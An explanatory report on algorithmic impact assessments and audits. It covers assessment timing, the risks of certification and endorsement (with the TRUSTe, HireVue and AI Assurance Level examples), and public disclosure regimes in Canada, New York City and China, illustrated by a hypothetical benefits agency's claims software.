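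Several interviewees said organisations often leave the assessment until late in a project, when changes are harder to make. Eleven said they rarely or never involve the people whose data is at stake, and five said they do. Twelve had no explicit standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. One said it is very hard to know whether an assessment's answers are accurate without testing them.

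Follow-up varied widely. Some interviewees checked that the organisation had put the agreed mitigations in place, while others could not see what happened after they handed over their recommendations. One said that finished assessments are set aside and forgotten. Another described projects that go ahead while staff are still working on the mitigations, with the organisation formally accepting the risk in the meantime. People can then start using a system before the safeguards described in its assessment exist.

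But a few interviewees described having real power over projects or suppliers. One blocks an activity if the risks are too high, and another would stop a project that was high-risk as a whole. A third used the bargaining power of a group of institutions to win audit rights from suppliers, so that independent auditors could check, for example, whether a supplier deleted data on time. These accounts establish that some assessors can stop a project, but not how often assessments do so, because they are self-reported and the researchers found the interviewees through professional networks and referrals.

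If the benefits agency's assessor reports in the last week before launch and has no authority to delay it, the assessment will probably produce a document without changing the system. A change is more likely if the assessor joins the project before the agency writes the contract and if the claims software cannot go live without their approval.

### Who controls the information

Selbst gives a reason to expect the weaker result from private firms. Only the people building a system have the knowledge and data needed to assess it, so regulators have to leave firms a lot of discretion over what to examine and how to describe it. The rules therefore work only if firms cooperate, and the profit motive and fear of liability can then shape the result.

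Hiring an outside assessor may not solve this. Selbst expects professional assessors to depend on the industry for their income and to benefit from a reputation for being friendly to clients. Some interviewees described related problems with suppliers. One said that suppliers often write their privacy assessments vaguely on purpose. Another said that a deployer may find a risk in a powerful developer's system and be unable to do anything about it.

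Amsterdam counts against this argument without refuting it. The city controlled the information, yet it measured its model's bias, gave journalists several versions of the model, and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share. But it was a public body under pressure from elected politicians and a recent national scandal, and a software company would have faced different pressures. ArriveCAN fits the argument fairly well, even though no private firm made the key decisions. The two agencies knew how the app issued notices, their published assessment gave contradictory answers, and outsiders learned the details from a commissioner who investigated after the harm had occurred.

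Selbst still values the records that imperfect assessments leave, and thinks that routinely writing things down may, over time, change what engineers consider normal. One official in the Dutch pilots hoped for the same, recalling that nobody thought about privacy until data protection law changed how organisations worked. The privacy interviews partly support this hope. After eight years of compulsory DPIAs, assessments are widespread and some assessors have real influence, but organisations still disagree about when to do one, who should do it and what a good one looks like.

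### Counting harms that did not happen

Failures like ArriveCAN are also much easier to find than successes, so a list of known cases will make assessments look worse than they are. A system that hurts people may lead to complaints, press coverage and an official investigation. But if an assessor persuades the benefits agency in an early meeting to drop its fraud queue, the only record may be a line in the minutes.

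Voluntary trials can make assessments look more effective than they are, because organisations that choose to do one are probably more careful to begin with. If their systems turn out better, the assessment may not be the reason. Even when a design changes after an assessment, the team might have made the same change after an ordinary test or a colleague's objection.

The Dutch pilots, Open Loop and the interview study did not compare assessed projects with similar projects that had no assessment. Wairimu and colleagues write that robust evidence of the benefits of privacy assessments is scarce.

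A government that already requires assessments could produce better evidence without exempting any project. It could randomly assign half of its new projects to complete the assessment during early design and the other half shortly before launch, then count the projects in each group whose design changed in an important way. Suppose 40% of projects change when the assessment comes late and 60% when it comes early. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the government would need about 97 projects in each group, so fifteen pilots would have been too few even with perfect records.

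A cheaper option for a single agency would be to have the project team write down what it intends to build before the first assessment meeting, date the document and lock it away. After launch, somebody outside the team could compare the plan with the finished system and ask where each difference came from. The agency would have a record, for example, that a fraud queue was dropped and of who had argued against the queue. To find out whether dropping it had spared claimants any harm, the agency would still need to know how the queue would have treated them. It could perhaps learn this by running the discarded design in the background on real claims.

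## Should an assessor certify or endorse a system as safe?

Few people who depend on a system will read its assessment, so somebody usually asks the assessor for a one-line answer. Suppose the benefits agency hires an outside firm to assess its claims software, and the minister wants to know whether the software is safe. The firm could reply in at least four ways.

### Four kinds of statement

| Statement | Example | What the firm commits to |
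|---|---|---|
| Description of findings | "We ran 8,000 valid claims through the software, and it sent three to the fraud queue." | It ran the test and reported the result accurately |
| Assurance conclusion | "We have reasonable assurance that the software sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid claims to the fraud queue." | The evidence supports this claim at this level of confidence |
| Certificate | "The software meets the government's standard for claims systems." | The software met every requirement of the standard when the firm examined it |
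| Endorsement | "The software is safe to use." | Every risk that matters is acceptable, in whatever use the reader has in mind |

A firm that only describes its findings, such as three mistakes in 8,000 claims, leaves readers to decide what they mean. An assurance conclusion adds the firm's judgement that the evidence is good enough to support a specific statement about the system. The firm could report its test honestly and still get this judgement wrong, for example if all 8,000 claims came from one office.

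A firm that certifies software is responsible only for whether the software meets the standard. If the standard has no rule about waiting times, software that keeps people waiting for a month can still pass.

An endorsement doesn't define what "safe" covers. The minister may take it to mean that the software won't cause a scandal, while a claimant may take it to mean that the rent money will arrive on time. The firm has vouched for both claims without saying what evidence would prove it wrong.

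### Why people want a verdict

A town council that wants to buy the same software may have no statistician, and a claimant will not read ninety pages about it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that credible outside audits would let buyers rely on shared work instead of each evaluating a system alone. They also argue that without such audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less. They are writing about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but both arguments apply to claims software too.

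A verdict also makes the assessor responsible for the conclusion. An assessor who only lists findings can later say that the client drew the wrong conclusion from them. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

Other industries have long certified products. Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer goods, and manufacturers pay for its certification when buyers avoid goods without it. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry supported federal certification because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it.

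A kettle is easier to certify than a language model. The certifier knows what people use kettles for, has decades of evidence about how they fail, and can expect next month's kettles to match the one tested. Mature certification systems also fail. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

### Why a verdict can mislead

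An auditor can assess a system accurately and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens. A company may submit its safest system for audit while running a riskier one elsewhere. It may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit without changing the model. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as with the benefits agency's 25-day queue and the housing office's 21-day eviction warning. The public product may be secure while thieves can reach the servers that hold the model.

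Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They also say auditors of frontier AI have no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee, a group of MPs, thinks the government should ultimately decide this and answer to Parliament for it. An assessor who calls a system safe is partly deciding what is acceptable, without the authority to do so.

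### What the UK's AI Security Institute declines to say

The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in its account of how it evaluates models that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It described its evaluations as preliminary and not comprehensive, did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and left responsibility for release with the developer. It called itself a "secondary check" and not a regulator.

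The AI Security Institute gave its reasons in a later post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. Its quickest tests are automatic and take a few days, but it considers them too inaccurate to support strong claims alone. Tests with more human effort take one to two weeks, and the most thorough take several weeks. Even then, the institute could not claim to have found the most a model can do, because a determined user might get more out of the model with better prompts, extra training or added software.

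More recent publications have kept to this position. The institute's December 2025 report on trends in AI found that safeguards were improving, with the time its testers took to find a general way past a model's safety rules rising from minutes to several hours between model generations. But every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the findings come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk.

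In July 2026 a UK institute warned that tests with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A test that finds no dangerous capability may therefore show only that the computing budget was too small.

The institute's work is useful even though it refuses to certify systems. Developers have fixed faults that it found before release. But a disclaimer also protects the organisation that writes it, and a government that wants someone to verify developers' safety claims still has no one to do so. The parliamentary committee lists the lack of independent verification as another of its ten gaps.

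### What happened when websites paid for a seal

Researchers can test whether a seal of approval deserves trust if they can find out how those with and without the seal behave. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) did this for websites. TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, charged sites up to $7,999 a year and let them display its seal, often on the page where customers signed up.

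Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with SiteAdvisor's ratings for roughly half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically, entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
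| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 different messages a week.

A seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Site operators with something to hide have more to gain from a seal, and they will buy one if the checks are easy to pass. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a member to change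 anything as a result.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average.

TRUSTe could have made the better objection that SiteAdvisor was measuring something else. TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Even if the seal was accurate by TRUSTe's own standard, Edelman argues that it could mislead users because they treated it as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe's terms forbade users from relying on its certifications.

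Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He also checked whether certified sites did badly only because they were more complex and had more for the tests to find. When he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did worse.

He found that the seal had deteriorated. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But he judged the early members by their later behaviour, and some bad early sites may have closed before anyone could test them.

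A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local business bureau. Only 3 (1%) of the 287 sites it had certified in the sample were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to establish that its seal was better than no seal, but the difference from TRUSTe's 5.4% is unlikely to be due to chance. The stricter checks were slow. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 privacy seals in total, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

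The study suggests that the outcome of certification depends on how thoroughly the certifier checks, and that thorough checks are hard to sell in large numbers. It does not show that all certification fails, and websites from two decades ago are a loose comparison for AI systems.

### How HireVue quoted its auditor

HireVue sells software that helps employers assess job applicants. In January 2021 it published the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to HireVue's press release (2021), the audit concluded that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

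ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for campus and early-career hires. A critique that Low (2021) reposted on a blog accused the company of using a partial quotation to imply that ORCAA had found no bias across HireVue's many products. The critic had seen a copy of the audit and did not think it supported that conclusion.

HireVue disclosed the scope in its release, which says that ORCAA examined an assessment for early-career candidates as a "representative use case". The dispute is therefore over whether one product can represent the rest. An assessment for warehouse managers might use different questions and training data, so somebody would have to show that it behaved like the one ORCAA examined.

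A reader would also need to know which version ORCAA had audited, because HireVue was changing the product. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports both the change and the audit. In *Industry leadership*, a company blog post, Zuloaga (2021) announced plans for more audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", so an auditor who accepted that brief would already know which result the client hoped for.

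Having ORCAA's name on the findings did not stop people from reading them more broadly than their scope justified. To avoid this, an assessor can state the scope and the result in the same sentence and require the client, by contract, to quote the whole sentence.

### Who pays the assessor, and who lets them in

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a team that reviews its own work, followed by a second team under the same managers, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with access rights it can enforce. Most outside audits of algorithms fall into the third grade.

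A fixed fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. Financial regulators often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits, because so few companies build frontier models. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry body that collects a levy could pay instead. There is little evidence about which would work best, so they recommend more research before anyone chooses.

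An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as money. The AI Security Institute is a government body, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. An evaluator in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if they don't pay it.

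Two checks can also fail together. *Who Audits Whom* considers an AI system that audits another one and may share its blind spots. Suppose the developer's own check misses a fault with probability *p*_A, the auditor misses it with probability *p*_B, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*_A *p*_B + ρ√(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Human assessors' misses can also be correlated, for example if a supplier and an outside firm both treat caseworkers' past decisions as correct.

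### Levels of assurance

Accountants can give limited or reasonable assurance, both of which go further than a list of findings but stop short of a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that, in their opinion, the statement is right in all material respects. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

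Their own proposal, led by Miles Brundage of the auditing research institute AVERI, extends this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build frontier AI.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; mostly queries to the model, plus some internal information | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
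| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the system's internals, staff interviews and internal records | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
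| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The AAL-1 example uses the accountant's negative wording, while the AAL-2 example is worded positively. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' rules. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

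The level measures how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. A hurried buyer could easily mistake a high level for a high safety rating, much as TRUSTe's users misread its seal. The plan is also largely untested above the first level, and some of its authors work for organisations that conduct such assessments or would benefit from demand for them. Even so, readers of an AAL-1 report would know that the auditor had largely taken the company's word. Few readers of HireVue's press release could have worked out whether any part of ORCAA's audit relied on the company's word in this way.

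The prices are far too high for most public agencies. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 to review its welfare model. But an agency can borrow the principle that assessors should state, for each conclusion, how confident they are and what kinds of error they could not have found.

Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. For frontier AI, there is no agreed threshold for how large a change should cause a conclusion to lapse. The benefits agency can set one more easily because it can list the few changes that would matter to its software.

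### Two ISO standards that are easy to confuse

A supplier may answer questions about safety by mentioning an international standard. Two standards with similar numbers have quite different uses.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A certification body can audit an organisation against these requirements and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI, so a well-run supplier can hold one and still sell software that misreads payslips, though it should notice and fix the problem sooner.

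ISO/IEC 42005, first published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and societies. It covers when and how to do an assessment, what to document, and how to fit the process into an organisation's management system (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to the British standards body's page, *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (BSI, 2025), it also includes a list of types of harm and benefit, a template, and help with ISO/IEC 42001 compliance.

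The claims software's supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and that it followed ISO/IEC 42005 in assessing the software. A buyer should be suspicious of a claim that the software is "certified safe under ISO/IEC 42005", because that document offers guidance and sets no pass mark for safety.

### Writing the conclusion

An outside assessor should always describe its findings, give assurance on specific claims where the evidence is good enough, and avoid blanket endorsements. A certificate is useful if the standard is precise and the certifier does its own checks and can withdraw the certificate later. Someone with the proper authority, usually the deployer or a regulator, should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

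Some auditors already work roughly like this. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers a hiring platform from Harver, has separate headings for Harver's responsibilities, the auditor's responsibilities, independence, the opinion and what was out of scope.

Suppose the claims software is called ClaimSort. An unsupported endorsement might read:

> We have completed a thorough assessment of ClaimSort and are satisfied that it is safe, fair and ready for use.

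A bounded conclusion would begin like this:

> We have reasonable assurance that ClaimSort 2.3 sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid claims to the fraud queue when the agency uses it only to order claims from people with one employer. This conclusion expires on 30 June 2027.

The rest of the statement would give the details.

| Part | The firm's wording |
|---|---|
| Version | ClaimSort 2.3, with the fraud threshold that the agency set on 1 October 2026. |
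| Use | The software decides which claims caseworkers open first. Staff sort claims from people with several employers by hand. |
| Evidence | We drew 8,000 valid claims at random from the past year. Two caseworkers who could not see the software's output had confirmed that each was valid. The software sent three to the fraud queue: one of the 7,600 from people with one employer, and two of the 400 from people with several. |
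| Exclusions | We did not test data security, how caseworkers treat people in the fraud queue, or whether errors fall more heavily on particular ethnic groups or on disabled people. We reach no conclusion about using the software to stop payments. |
| Residual risk | The agency expects 950,000 valid claims a year from people with one employer. Our best estimate is that 125 will go to the fraud queue, but the number could be as high as about 590 (95% upper limit). Each could mean a delay of up to ten working days. The agency's chief executive accepted this risk on 1 December 2026. |
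| Independence | The agency paid us a fixed fee. The supplier did not see the test claims, and we do no other work for the supplier or the agency. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the supplier updates the model, the agency changes the threshold, or the agency puts the queues to a new use. |

The firm left out people with several employers because two mistakes in their 400 claims are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.6%, sixteen times the limit in its conclusion. The average over all 8,000 claims would still have been just under 1 in 1,000, so the firm could have included these people without saying anything false, but they would then have relied on a figure that came almost entirely from other people's claims.

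The agency's press office will prefer the endorsement, so the contract should require anyone who quotes the firm to quote both sentences of the bounded conclusion. The minister can still announce that the software is safe enough to order these claims until June, but that judgement is then the minister's, and a claimant who disagrees knows to challenge the minister.

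## Who gets to read the assessment, and what can they check?

A claimant needs to know what the minister relied on before they can challenge the minister's decision. An agency can keep its assessment internal, show it to a regulator, publish a summary or publish the full text.

### Four degrees of disclosure

| Degree | Who reads what | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Kept inside | Only the agency and its assessor read it | Nothing, unless someone leaks it or a court orders its release |
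| Shown to a regulator | The regulator reads all or most of it | At most, that the agency filed something |
| Summarised in public | Everyone reads a short account, usually by the agency | Whether the summary contradicts itself or other public facts |
| Published in full | Everyone reads the whole assessment | Whether the reasoning holds together, and whether the figures fit what people see for themselves |

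Publishing an assessment lets people challenge its claims but does not make them true. Suppose the benefits agency publishes its outside firm's conclusion that the claims software sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid claims from people with one employer to the fraud queue. A welfare advice office that helped 500 people with such claims can then count how many ended up in that queue. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding five or more would be less than 1 in 5,000.

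Five cases would therefore justify demanding an explanation, but they would not prove the firm wrong, because all five people might work for one employer whose payslips the software misreads. The office can make this check only because the firm published a number and defined what it counted.

### What Canada publishes

Canadian departments must publish the final results of an AIA before a system goes into production. After privacy officials have reviewed the text, departments post the results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data.

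The published file contains the department's answers and score (20 pages for the Employment Insurance workload tool), but it does not have to contain the supporting evidence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments only to "be prepared to provide the documentary evidence upon request." A reader can confirm that a department claims to have a process for testing its data for bias, but cannot check whether the process works.

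Expert reviewers fill part of this gap for systems at Level II and above. According to a 2025 Government of Canada guide, they examine both the AIA and its supporting documents. Under the 2023 text of the directive, the department had to publish the complete review or a plain-language summary before launch, so the public could read the opinion of someone who had seen the evidence.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It found yes-or-no answers with no room to elaborate, and only a general description of the training data. It concluded that policymakers could not use the assessment to hold the designers responsible or to recommend improvements. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that more detailed questions have since been added, along with more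 space to explain impacts and mitigations. The criticism therefore applies less to assessments completed after June 2025.

Even thin answers have been useful to outsiders. Teresa Scassa could spot the contradiction in the ArriveCAN assessment only because the form was public. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, British Columbia immigration lawyer William Tao uses the immigration department's assessments as his main public source on the systems that affect his clients, although he has criticised the AIA process.

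### How many assessments are missing?

The Open Government Portal had 22 AIAs by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* that nearly half concerned the immigration department. The portal has since added at least three: one on inspections of employers who hire foreign workers, one on facial recognition for passports and one on study permit extensions. That makes at least 25, and there appears to be no published total for 2026.

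In November 2025 the government also published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions. Twenty-five is about 6% of 409, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the duty to publish an AIA covers only systems in production that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The register also includes early research projects and some production systems that do not help decide anything about a client.

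*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, about 160, were in production and that 86% were for government employees to use. Many of these help staff to search, summarise or translate documents. But a system that only staff use can still need an AIA. For example, officers use the workload tool internally, but it affects whose benefits they recalculate.

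Das and colleagues cite another count, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. That figure has the same weakness, because nobody has established how many of the 303 needed one.

The register could show whether each system has an AIA by adding one column. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, recommends linking each entry to its AIA, or at least recording whether the department did one and when it was last updated. The column should also allow "not required", with a reason that readers could dispute.

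Readers of Canada's federal AI register see only the systems that departments have listed. Officials compiled it from existing sources, including published AIAs and answers to parliamentary questions. It leaves out AI in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, though Das and colleagues note that it could be listed under another.

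To find out what the entries omit, one of the four researchers coded each entry against a framework for studying public-sector algorithms. The framework covers the algorithm, the surrounding bureaucracy and the judgement left to staff. The other three researchers discussed and refined the codes, but the team did not calculate how often coders agreed. The team also did not examine the systems themselves, so the study is evidence about the descriptions, not about how well the systems work.

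About a quarter of the register's entries did not specify what data the system used. Few mentioned how staff learn to interpret its output, and many did not indicate that it could be wrong. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system listed. Its entry has almost nothing about how officers use the flags, so a traveller they stop cannot find out whether they had to act on the flag.

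The Government of Canada calls the register an early version. It had promised details including how departments trained each model and checked it for bias. It held a public consultation from January to March 2026 and planned to report the results that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

### Assessments of rejected projects

In the NMIP process, the Data Access Committee's decision also determines what the public sees. Applicants who get access to the scans must publish their AIAs, with a contact for questions. Rejected applicants can choose whether to publish theirs. The committee may publish anonymised, general observations about rejected applications, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's guide does not require it to.

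There are good reasons for the rule. A rejected team has received no patient data through the platform, so the public has less of a claim to see its plans. Publication could also reveal a product idea to competitors or discourage small companies from applying.

Readers who see only the approved assessments can't make the most informative comparison, which is with the rejected ones. Suppose the committee approves 30 projects and rejects 10. A patient who reads the 30 approved assessments cannot tell whether the rejected teams had worse plans, or had similar plans and described their risks more frankly. If nobody publishes the number of rejections, the patient doesn't even know whether the committee ever rejects a project.

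Future applicants may also repeat a mistake the committee has already seen. A rejected team may train its product on other scans, and a hospital may then buy it without learning why the committee objected.

The committee could avoid most of this by publishing the number of applications and a short reason for each refusal, without naming the team. If a product might still reach patients, the committee could also send the full file to the medical regulator.

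Successful teams have two weeks to add answers to the committee's concerns before publication. This makes the final document more useful but can hide which harms the team found itself and which the committee had to point out. Readers could tell them apart if the additions were dated.

### New York's hiring law and the meaning of silence

New York City's Local Law 144 is a bias-audit law, much narrower than an AIA requirement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year, post the results online and notify candidates. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and so whether they have anything to publish.

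The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer could publish this ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not establish whether most of the employers were breaking the law.

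The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties depending on how they use it, which applicants can't see. If an applicant can't find an employer's audit, the employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might also be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or have seen the results and chosen to hide them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance."

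Compliance could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 with reports. That range is so wide that it is almost useless for judging the law.

The published results may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The fine for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

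This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get ratios above 0.8. If half of those 60 publish but only two of the other 40 do, 30 of the 32 published reports (94%) will show ratios above 0.8, compared with 60% of all the audits.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later gathered 116 audits published up to early November 2024. It describes how hard they were to find, since each employer posts its own and the city has no central collection. The larger total does not show that compliance had improved, because this team tried to find every audit, while the students looked at a sample of employers.

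Readers who find two audits may not be able to compare them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law up to June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from the compliance website RiskTemplate. In an announcement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the department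 struggled most when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

The department relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. In September 2026, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reported that state auditors had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report included a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more of their tools, or that they are using more AI.

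A law could require every employer above a certain size to file one of three statements: that it uses no such tool, that it uses one that is exempt for a stated reason, or that its audit can be found at a given address. Filing nothing would then itself be a breach. Some employers would lie, but a regulator can investigate a false statement more easily than the absence of one.

### Text too general to test

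A published document can also give readers almost nothing to check. Since March 2022, Chinese companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the first 30 filings that August. Most of the public versions were a single page with six short answers.

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. Its description of the algorithm amounts to this formula:

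score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

The filing does not explain how Weibo measures any of the four terms in this formula. Suppose topic A's popularity scores add up to 900 and topic B's add up to 600. B can still rank higher if A's coefficient is 0.5 and B's is 1.0, because the totals are then 450 and 600. Users don't know the coefficients, which can vary between topics, so almost any ranking fits the formula and no user could prove the description false.

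The regulator gets more information than the public. Sheehan and Du found screenshots in the registry's user manual showing that companies are asked to name their training datasets and sources, say whether they use biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The public cannot see the self-assessment or learn how the regulator defines security.

The regulator receives a fuller file than the public, which gets a summary. How well this works depends on the regulator. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. They also found no sign that the regulator gets the underlying code. Still, they think officials can use the filings to learn what they don't know and what to demand next.

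Scholars later disagreed about how much power the registry gives the regulator over generative AI. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Huyue Zhang describes the process as mere registration, while Sheehan thinks officials came to treat it more like licensing. Users cannot check the algorithms under either interpretation.

### Should agencies publish everything?

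A supplier may fear that a full report would reveal trade secrets and help competitors copy its software. But readers mostly need to know what the assessor tested and how often the software failed, which they can learn without seeing the code. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, the government keeps the right to access and test proprietary systems for audits, investigations and court cases, and can authorise outside experts to do so, with safeguards against disclosure. The benefits agency should settle in its contract what it can inspect and what it can publish, because a supplier could otherwise call the error rate a trade secret.

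If the agency publishes the exact rules for its fraud queue, dishonest claimants can evade them. The agency can withhold those rules and still publish how many valid claims the software misdirects. Scassa accepts secrecy for systems that defend against cyberattacks or serve national security, but thinks that facial recognition and predictive policing should be public. The Dutch government's register has 13 entries on policing, including both kinds of system, so some disclosure is possible.

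Publishing results for small groups can identify people. If only two claimants in a village have a particular disability and the report mentions one wrongful fraud flag among them, their neighbours may guess whose it was. The agency can merge small groups in the public version, but this can hide a much higher error rate for one of them. A regulator or another independent reader should therefore see the separate figures.

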